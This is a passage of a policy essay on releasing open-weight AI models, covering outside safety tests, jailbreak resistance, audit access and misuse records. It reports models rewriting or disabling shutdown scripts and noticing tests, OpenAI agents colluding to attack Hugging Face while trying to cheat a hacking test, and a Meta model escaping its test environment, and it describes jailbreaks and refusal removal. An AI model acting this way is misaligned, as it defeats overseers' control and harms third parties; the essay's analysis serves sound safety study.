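Readers have less information than the lab did because the lab summarised the four organisations' findings jointly. They can't easily tell, for example, whether FAR.AI was more worried about biology than Apollo was about sabotage. METR's separate account of gpt-oss at least shows where METR and the developer disagreed.

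The timing also made the decision awkward to challenge. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were available at the launch on 15 July. The lab's essay on how it had assessed them came 16 days later. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that the model card released with the weights, which describes the model and its tests, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

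### A DeepSeek model with and without guardrails

DeepSeek commissioned a broader outside test of V4 Pro 0813, a model it had released on 13 August 2026. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published the results in late November. By then the weights had been public for more than three months, so the findings could inform users and later releases but not the decision to release this model.

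According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page report covers 36 evaluations: 16 of what the model could do, 13 of how it tended to behave and seven of how well it resisted attacks. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor from April and with three rivals, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) places the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human scores on some biology tests, and it might help people who lack the knowledge with certain tasks, such as working out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

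Concordia also tested the model with and without additional guardrails. With them, it broke safety rules much less often and was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

The difference was particularly large under attack. Concordia used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the request to get past refusals. These lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails, which aren't included in the download, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

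Even the unguarded results don't show the worst case. Concordia tested the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. This can reveal weak refusals, but not what the model could do after an attacker retrained it. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did examine the effects of retraining, though it covered fewer kinds of risk.

The model's rewriting of its own shutdown script drew more attention than any other finding, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the situation as a game and behave worse, so Concordia urges caution about these results.

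Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, ran a similar test on a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of runs after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Because the rate depended so heavily on one added instruction, neither figure predicts how often the model would interfere with shutdown in ordinary use. Fangcun, too, found that the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested.

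The problem extends beyond DeepSeek. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that several leading Chinese and Western models could recognise safety tests, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

When testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, either the model can't give it or the testers didn't find the right way to ask. It takes a lot of effort to tell which. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt. Testers who make 300 independent attempts still have about a 5% chance of never seeing it work (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). After publication, thousands of people can try, and any of them can share what worked.

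Training the model for the dangerous task reduces this problem, but only if the training is good. Testers can check their skill by practising on a model in which the developer has hidden an ability. If they can't recover an ability they know is there, their failure to find one in the new model is only weak evidence that it has none.

METR's recommendations had to fit into 14 business days, which left no time for a new laboratory experiment with human volunteers. Wallace and colleagues admit that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for important steps in an attack. A model might do well on such questions and still be useless to a beginner in a laboratory, or do poorly and still help in some way the questions don't cover.

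The developer's control over testing causes a different kind of error. A company can choose testers it expects to be sympathetic, limit what they examine, or publish only the tests on which its model looks good. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model, for example, presented it as competitive with leading American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) committed to a set of tests for V4 before seeing the results, and on tests missing from DeepSeek's report, it found that V4 did worse at some reasoning and multi-step tasks, including a hacking test. DeepSeek's selection made its model look more capable, but a company could just as easily select tests that make a model look safe.

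To guard against this, Concordia agreed a fee in advance that didn't depend on the outcome, and it says DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. But it also has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, and in September it worked with Z.ai on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was one of the rivals in Concordia's DeepSeek report. The unflattering jailbreak results suggest that Concordia didn't simply please its client, and they agree with an earlier test by FAR.AI. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle. Even so, a firm that hopes to work for the same few developers again has a reason to judge them leniently.

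Fangcun avoided this conflict in its test of V4.1 Flash-1017 by taking no money, free computing resources or private access from DeepSeek. As a result, it could use only the public service. Before a release, outsiders can't examine the weights unless the developer lets them, so the testers who can learn most usually depend on the company they are judging. A government could require that access, or a common fund could pay for the work, so that the testers' income wouldn't depend on the developer's approval.

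The results of a sound test also become outdated, because published weights stay available while the tools around them improve. The retrained gpt-oss struggled with hacking largely because it was bad at managing long tasks. Better software for splitting up the work and tracking progress might fix some of that without further training in hacking, and Wallace and colleagues say others had already improved results with such tools. Attackers can also use newer models to prepare training data, or have a newer model plan the work and leave only the forbidden steps to the old one.

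### What staged release adds

Staged release could address some of these problems by giving testers more time and evidence before the weights are public. People may misuse a hosted preview in ways no tester imagined. Thinking Machines Lab tried staged release on a small scale when it previewed Inkling-Small alongside Inkling and held back the smaller model's weights until it had finished testing. Both sets of weights were public by the end of July, so the delay lasted at most 16 days.

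A hosted trial mostly shows how people behave when they know the provider is watching. The people a developer worries about most have good reason to wait until they can download the model. If the preview has filters, they may explain a low rate of harmful answers, as they partly did in Concordia's guarded results. The developer would still need to study a version without filters and run a worst-case fine-tuning test.

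The stages may also become a formality. Once a company has announced an open-weight release, customers will plan for it and rivals will try to release first. A preview protects people only if bad results can still lead the developer to cancel the release of the weights. That is easier to believe when the developer has said beforehand which results would make it cancel.

Staged release is therefore most useful alongside a worst-case test. The test shows what a capable attacker could do, and the preview may reveal that the testers checked for the wrong dangers. A preview also lets several outside teams work one after another, which is hard to arrange in the last two weeks before a launch.

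### Published tests and European law

SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese models and the survey by Casper and colleagues both suggest that most developers publish far less than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. SemiAnalysis gave minor variants the same weight as flagship models, so its count may understate how well Chinese companies test their most important models.

Outside testing became more common among Chinese developers in late 2026. Tencent had two safety firms, Fangcun and Alice, test Hy4 before release, Stan reports. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has also used outside assessors, according to dnoticias.pt. But The Straits Times still described Fangcun's DeepSeek report as an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

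Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but not if they carry systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of weights active at any moment by the number of training tokens, and then by six. According to Willison, Inkling has 41 billion active weights and trained on 45 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12), or about 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The estimate is rough, and a provider can argue that its model shouldn't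 be classified as a systemic risk, but the calculation shows that the rule covers some open-weight models below the frontier.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their models with as much skill as realistic attackers would have, and to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a suitable assessment, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. They also agree not to release a model whose risk they judge unacceptable. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

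The Code gives outside testers a firmer role than they had in most earlier releases, but signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's thresholds. In 2026 the European AI Office chose 20 organisations, including Concordia AI, for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues more generally that current rules are not equipped to handle the risks of open-weight models.

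### What would justify an irreversible release

To justify publishing a powerful model's weights, a test would have to show that the model stays below a stated level of danger after a serious attempt to make it more dangerous. The developer would publish that level before testing, so that it couldn't change the level after seeing the results. As in a test of a refusal defence, outside testers would need the weights and would report their most harmful result. They would also choose at least some of the tests, have enough time to retrain the model, and be free to publish their findings without the developer's approval.

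For example, a developer might ask novices to carry out a difficult but harmless laboratory task that requires many of the same skills as a dangerous one. Suppose the developer promises not to publish a model if more than 30% of the novices succeed with the model's help. With the most helpful tampered version, 15% succeed, but the study is small, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 20%. The testers add 6 percentage points for better tools in the coming years, which brings the total to 26%, so the model passes. If a second team with a larger budget then trained a version that raised the measured result to 22%, the same allowances for study size and better tools would bring the total to 33%, and the developer should keep the weights private.

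These numbers are invented. A real decision would need separate limits for biology, hacking and other dangers, and a choice between counting all the help a model gives and counting only what it adds to existing models. When nobody can reverse the release, a limit on total help has the advantage that it doesn't rise just because a rival has published something dangerous.

The allowance for future tools would be the hardest figure to defend, but researchers can gather evidence for it now. The gpt-oss weights have not changed since August 2025, so testers could repeat OpenAI's experiments on them with the best current tools and training data, and measure how much more dangerous the model has become. A small allowance may be enough if its scores have barely changed, but if they have risen sharply, developers would need a much larger one before releasing any stronger model.

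## Whether existing models are the right yardstick

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both justified publishing their weights partly by comparing their models with open models already available. If a new model gives an attacker little that an older one doesn't, publishing it should do little extra harm. The strength of this argument depends on which older models are used for the comparison, and on whether anyone tracks how much risk successive releases add in total.

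### Why count only the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave this kind of argument a structure. They found that earlier studies of misuse disagreed partly because each had examined a different part of the problem under different assumptions. They proposed six steps, which also appear in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness:

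1. State who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Assess the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Assess the defences that would exist without open models.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the published weights add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

A fraudster who wants to send emails that appear to come from a bank can already write them himself, and filters already block many of them. An open model might improve his spelling and save him time, but if the filters mostly check the sender and the links, better prose may not get many more emails through. The added risk could therefore be small even though the model writes excellent fraudulent emails.

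The argument for comparing a new model with existing ones is strongest when an equally capable model is already public. Withholding the new one then protects almost nobody, because fraudsters will use the existing one, while hospitals and researchers lose whatever the new one does better. If we counted all the harm a model could do, including harm that a search engine makes just as easy, we would have to object to search engines too.

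When Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models add beyond that of earlier technologies. They thought the added risk was low in some cases. But a release may add risk that research hasn't yet found, so developers who borrow the argument still have to do the method's fourth step, which is to assess the evidence of added risk.

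### How small steps accumulate

The main objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose testers score models out of 100 for how much they help with hacking, and the best open model scores 50. At 65, a person with no training could use the model to break into a typical hospital's network. Every developer assumes that a model adds little risk if it scores no more than five points above the best open model. If five developers release models in turn, the best score could reach 65 by the third release and 75 by the fifth, even though each release follows the rule.

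| Release | Score | Rise over the previous best | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 57 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 61 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 64 | 3 | 14 |
| E | 67 | 3 | 17 |

Release E crosses the danger line, but its developer sees only a three-point rise, the same as for B and D. The rule would have stopped a company from going from 50 to 67 in a single release, but the score rose over several releases, so nobody had to decide whether the public should have a model that scores 67.

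All five developers told the truth about their own models. The trouble is that each release becomes part of the yardstick for the next.

Something similar has happened with general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 in its May 2025 version. Later open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot scored 145.8, 146.5, 148.2 and, in April 2026, 151.6. No single increase was larger than 3.6 points, but the total was 9.4, more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each model's uncertainty range overlaps the previous model's, but the first and last ranges don't overlap. A developer who compared each model only with the one before it could have reported no clear difference every time. The index doesn't measure danger, so these scores show how small increases add up, not that any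 developer exceeded a safety limit.

The objection applies more strongly to developers than to Kapoor and colleagues, whose second and third steps use a world without open models as the baseline. On that baseline, releases A to D wouldn't justify release E. Developers who compare a model with the latest open one are instead using a baseline that rises as open models improve.

E's developer can't undo the release of A to D, so they are right to compare E with the previous best model when working out what E alone will change. But that comparison doesn't work for judging a policy under which everyone keeps publishing models.

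### Would a fixed limit work?

One reply is to set a limit that doesn't change when rivals publish models. With a limit of 65, releases A to D go ahead and E stays private, though D passes only if its developer makes no allowance for test error.

The limit gets harder to defend once a developer breaks it. Suppose a rival publishes a model that scores 68. E's developer can keep its own model private, but attackers will download the rival's, so the added-risk argument applies again in full. This is a good reason to want the same tests to bind every developer, as Amodei does. Without such a rule, a developer could promise never to be the first to exceed the limit. If all five had made and kept that promise, the example would have ended at 64. But if even one developer broke it, the others would be free to exceed the limit too.

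A fixed limit could also rise over time, for example if hospitals repaired their networks so that a novice needed a model scoring 75 to break in.

### Would comparison with closed models work?

Kapoor, Bommasani and others had also suggested closed models as a baseline, in a policy brief that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* summarises. This baseline is even more permissive if used carelessly. If the best closed model scores 80, all five releases score well below it. Closed models also keep improving, so an open model that stayed a few months behind would always pass, however dangerous it became.

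A better comparison is with the help an attacker can actually get from the closed model. Suppose filters, refusals and account bans make the 80-point closed model only as useful to an attacker as an unguarded model scoring 55. Release E then gives the attacker 12 points more than they could get before, even though it scores much lower than the closed model. OpenAI allowed for part of this when it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, but that comparison assumes an attacker can largely bypass a hosted model's safeguards.

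DeepSeek's levels also depend on closed models, but its red-line analysis adds an absolute limit to the decision, provided that DeepSeek sets the red line sensibly.

### How far behind open models are

Comparing open models with closed ones also helps estimate how much warning defenders get. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well.

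In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier in general ability by an average of four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July study of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares closed models with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, CAISI, covers both general ability and hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, which is for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

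| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models, on average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

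AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from some that a data analyst might manage to some that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it used few networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so real ones may be harder to attack.

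In 2025 AISI had found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in hacking ability, so the gap seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's October figure is a reason not to assume it will close completely, although the two groups use different tests. Closed models had also moved sharply ahead in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen.

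Measuring the lag between models in months can understate the difference in their abilities. Mythos Preview came out only about two months before GLM-5.2, but CAISI reports that it scored 57.2% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.

Scores also leave out price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 44 with V4-Pro. A release can therefore add risk by making the same help much cheaper, even if it scores no higher than existing models.

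### What GLM-5.2 refuses

The non-profit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology. But GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful purposes), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

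GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. When CAISI asked it to build attacks step by step without saying that the purpose was malicious, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Its refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the help could be used for.

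Such results can depend on how testers access the model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that tests through a hosted service might give different results, especially tests of safeguards. Its testers did not alter the built-in refusals, so their results show how easily someone could misuse the model just by typing requests.

These refusal rates matter for the yardstick because CAISI tested the closed models' capabilities using versions without the provider's filters, which the public can't get. An ordinary customer who asks a stronger hosted model for help with an attack may get less help than GLM-5.2 would give. In July 2026 this happened to a company trying to defend itself.

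### When the defender needed an open model

That month intruders broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through the company's internal systems over a weekend. An AI agent system ran the whole attack. Fortune (2026) describes it as apparently among the first real attacks of its kind.

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. This obstacle differed somewhat from the lack of access that Philip Rathle described. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally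 also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

The attackers were OpenAI's closed models, which OpenAI says were looking for information that would help them cheat on a hacking test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, and an open model helped with the cleanup.

This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but it is one case, reported by a company whose business is hosting open models. GLM-5.2 helped investigate the attack, not detect it. Providers could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted version of their models. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that, before an emergency, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves. A verified account with a hosted provider wouldn't fully replace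 that, because defenders would have to send the attacker's data to the provider and depend on its permission during a crisis.

### Software can change quickly, vaccines can't

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox web browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025, and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

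Opus 4.6 is a closed model, but GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's shorter tasks and in CAISI's hacking tests, so a security team could perhaps now do similar work with a downloaded model.

Attackers could use such a model too. Firefox's code is public, so a repair can reveal where a flaw is before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws with AI therefore helps defenders only if the updates reach people quickly. A browser that updates itself may be repaired before an attack arrives, but a hospital scanner that nobody has updated since 2019 probably won't be.

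Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start with GLM-5.3. It held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company worked with vetted security partners during that time. Two weeks may be enough to repair a few urgent flaws. The lag behind closed models gives defenders several more months, if they can get access to those models and use the time.

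In biology, a head start of several months is much less useful, because Amodei estimates that a vaccine would take years. Even if a closed model designed a perfect vaccine on the day of its release, an open model of the same ability could arrive before the clinical trials finished.

Parts of a biological attack are slow too, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can prepare some defences in advance, for example by stockpiling masks and screening DNA orders. But these measures don't depend much on whether defenders have the newest model. The July letter's claim that broad access helps defenders is plausible for well-maintained software, doubtful for neglected software and weakest for biology.

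### What data would settle the argument

Better records of real attacks would help most. When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was open or closed. OpenAI supplied the answer, having spotted the activity in its own systems. Nobody keeps such records for open models on private computers, so published cases of misuse come largely from hosted services. This can make closed models look more misused than open ones.

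Investigators could fill part of the gap by recording which model an attacker used, whether someone had altered it, and whether an older model or an ordinary hacking tool would have been enough. Suppose they study 100 serious intrusions and find that attackers used a newly released model in 30. If older tools would have worked in 24 of those, the release added six intrusions.

The same subtraction applies to defensive use. If security teams repaired 200 flaws with the new model but could have repaired 170 of them with a hosted one, the release added 30 repairs. Providers of hosted models could help by publishing how often they block security teams and how many of those teams later prove to be genuine. The added harm and added benefit still wouldn't be directly comparable, since one intrusion at a power company may matter more than 30 repairs to a photo app. But we would know whether each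 was large or small, which nobody can currently say for most open releases.

Waiting for a count of biological attacks would be irresponsible, so the evidence has to come from experiments in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the new model, and from exercises that measure how long a health system takes to produce and distribute a countermeasure.

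## Whether audit access can replace closed control

Nobody can switch off published weights, but the signatories of the July letter think widespread inspection makes up for that. Whether it does depends on how much outsiders can see and what anyone can do about the faults they find.

### Three levels of audit access

At the first level of audit access, auditors can only send requests to a model and read its replies. At the second, they also have the weights, so they can study the model's internal activity, retrain it and run it without the provider's filters. At the third, they can also read the developer's documents and training data, search its logs and question its staff.

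Suppose a developer claims that it removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data. An auditor who can only send requests might ask the model about those viruses, but a poor answer could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the answer is a disguised refusal. An auditor with the weights could retrain the model on the subject and measure how quickly it learns, which gives better but still indirect evidence. An auditor with the training data could search it for the papers.

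Publishing the weights gives everyone the second level of access but not the third. A few developers also publish their training data, but outsiders still can't question the staff or find out which worrying test results they decided to ignore. Even the second level can have legal limits. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder tests of their safeguards.

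Auditors don't always move through the levels in order. When METR reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing gpt-oss, it read documents and questioned staff but did not assess the model's overall capabilities.

Cryptography might one day let outsiders check some claims about training without seeing the data. In a method called proof of training, the developer produces a mathematical record showing that it trained the model in a certain way, for example without using particular documents. Casper and colleagues say this would currently take far too much computing power for a model with billions of weights. They expect it to be useful only in niche cases even if the computing power needed falls.

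### What control does and what an audit does

| Function | Closed control | Audit | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Staff test the model and see how customers use it | Outsiders look for faults the staff missed | Anyone can test the model and look inside it |
| Checking claims | The provider can only check itself | Auditors compare claims with data, logs and staff accounts | Anyone can check claims about the weights, but not about the data or the developer's decisions |
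| Detecting misuse | The provider scans requests and investigates suspicious accounts | Auditors can check how much the scanning misses | Companies that host copies can watch their own customers; nobody watches private copies |
| Identifying users | Accounts, payments and network addresses give clues | Auditors can check whether the identity rules work | Download sites and hosts may have some account details |
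| Blocking requests | Filters can stop a request or an answer | Auditors can measure how often the filters fail | Refusal training works until someone removes it, and whoever runs the model decides whether to add filters |
| Patching | The provider changes the model for every customer | Auditors can confirm that the repair works | The developer can publish a corrected version, but users choose whether to install it |
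| Withdrawing | The provider switches the model off | Auditors can recommend it | Download sites can remove the model, but existing copies keep working |

Auditors perform the first two functions well, and they check claims better than the provider does, because the provider has an incentive to judge itself leniently. For the other five, they can only assess how well someone else uses a power, such as the power to block requests, and that assessment is no use if nobody has the power.

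An open release therefore makes a model's weights easier to audit, because thousands of people can look for flaws in them, but it leaves auditors no central record of misuse to inspect.

### A serious flaw on day thirty

Suppose two companies release equally capable models on 1 March, one as a hosted service and the other as published weights. On 31 March a researcher finds that a certain kind of request gets both models to write working ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

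The first company adds a filter that afternoon. It searches a month of logs and finds 40 accounts that made such requests. Most seem to belong to curious users or security researchers, but five look criminal, so it bans those five and warns the police. A week later it replaces the model with a corrected version for every customer. The owners of the banned accounts may return under other names, and any ransomware they already obtained still works.

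Anyone with suitable hardware can reproduce the flaw in the second company's model and look for its cause, so a university team might suggest a repair before the first company's staff have one. The second company publishes a corrected version within the week. Hospitals and app makers install it because they don't want to run a model that writes ransomware.

But if this model is as popular as gpt-oss-120b was, people will have downloaded it about three million times by then. Some of those downloads are repeats, and many copies sit unused. Even if the corrected version replaced 95% of the downloaded copies, 150,000 would remain, and the criminals would be among the people least likely to switch. The company also has no logs, so it can't search for the five criminals or tell how many there were.

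Inspection and voluntary updates come closest to replacing closed control when users and the developer want the same thing. If a flaw mainly hurt the people running the model, for example by leaking their passwords, they would want the corrected version, and an open-weight developer could deal with the problem much as an ordinary software company does.

An audit on 20 February could have helped both companies, but it would have mattered more to the second because it was the last chance to keep the ransomware flaw from the criminals.

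### What providers catch

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) provides the most detailed evidence in these sources that closed control catches real misuse. It describes a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that Claude had written.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. Anthropic banned more accounts, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify what the user was doing.

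The three Anthropic employees gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model could help, and how much damage resulted or might have. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The employees note that better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude itself graded the users' technical skill, but removing that part of the score hardly changed the ranking.

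A study like this depends on a record of what users asked for. Anthropic used the results to update its classifiers, and it now sends some requests that could serve either attack or defence through a programme for verified security workers. An open-weight developer can learn from misuse in this way only if it happens on a service the developer hosts itself.

Closed control can also limit the help a user gets before anyone bans them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a researcher in a region Anthropic doesn't serve. The researcher spent several weeks planning work on bird flu and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on the stronger models blocked the most dangerous biology, so the researcher had to use two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that Claude mainly gave clerical help with data analysis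 and study design. With open-weight models, the researcher could have chosen the strongest one available.

Anthropic chose the cases behind these figures, judged their seriousness and reported its own success. The 832 bans show that it catches some attackers, but not what share. They would be most of the attackers if 1,000 people misused the model, but less than 1% if 100,000 did. Auditors with access to the logs could estimate the share by planting test accounts that imitate attackers and counting how many Anthropic finds.

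### What providers miss

Anthropic's reports also describe many failures of control. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless. A group in northern Yemen got some help from Claude with rocket guidance software, although the safeguards blocked many of its requests. By the time Anthropic banned the group, its members had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

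Identifying the user can be hard even with full logs. In one case, the account belonged to a company whose access key criminals had stolen and used for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a reseller used a single account to relay traffic for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The platform behind the chikungunya request sent its traffic through a service that kept no record of the content.

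A provider also sees only what happens on its own servers. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build targeting software and connected that software to a model on a private network. Anthropic could ban the researcher from Claude but not from that model.

Jailbreaks are another weakness, as the *International AI Safety Report* and FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro showed. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that people have used popular hosted chatbots to plan mass violence despite their guardrails.

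An open model's refusals can be removed permanently, but the provider of a hosted model may notice a jailbreak, block it for everyone and investigate who used it. The attacker then has to find another. This makes misuse slower and riskier for the attacker, but someone who needs only one good answer may get it before the provider acts.

Banning customers or checking their identities would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, running in one of the company's tests. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

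METR then investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Outsiders could not have counted those messages by studying the weights. They needed records of what the agents did, which belong to the third level of access.

Meta had a smaller failure. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a hacking test that an outside firm had set up wrongly, and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after making the model publicly available.

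These cases are good reasons to audit closed developers but weak evidence for publishing weights. OpenAI could at least stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. If someone else had run the same agents on private machines, investigators might never have found the logs.

### An audit of the original says little about its copies

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The next month, a start-up in Palo Alto began selling access to a version without many of the model's usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

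In Anthropic's tests, the original GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic's staff removed the model's built-in refusals, it refused only 6% of the time. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, refused 14% after the same treatment.

An auditor could therefore have examined the original model and truthfully reported that it refused most harmful requests, without telling the start-up's customers anything useful about the model they were buying.

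Audit findings about the model's abilities apply much better to altered copies. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Mythos. Removing a model's refusals needn't remove much of its skill, so an auditor who measured this ability in the original could warn that altered copies would probably have it too. Further training could make a copy even more dangerous, so an audit of an open-weight model needs to include a worst-case fine-tuning test.

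Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for more regulation, so it has reasons to publicise weak safeguards in an open model. But the original model's refusal rate reflected well on Z.ai, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests.

Auditing every copy is not realistic. WXXI News counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered with just one method to remove refusals. If a proper audit took five people two weeks, auditing 6,000 models would take more than 1,100 person-years. Automated tests would be much faster, but they would miss more, and new copies would keep appearing.

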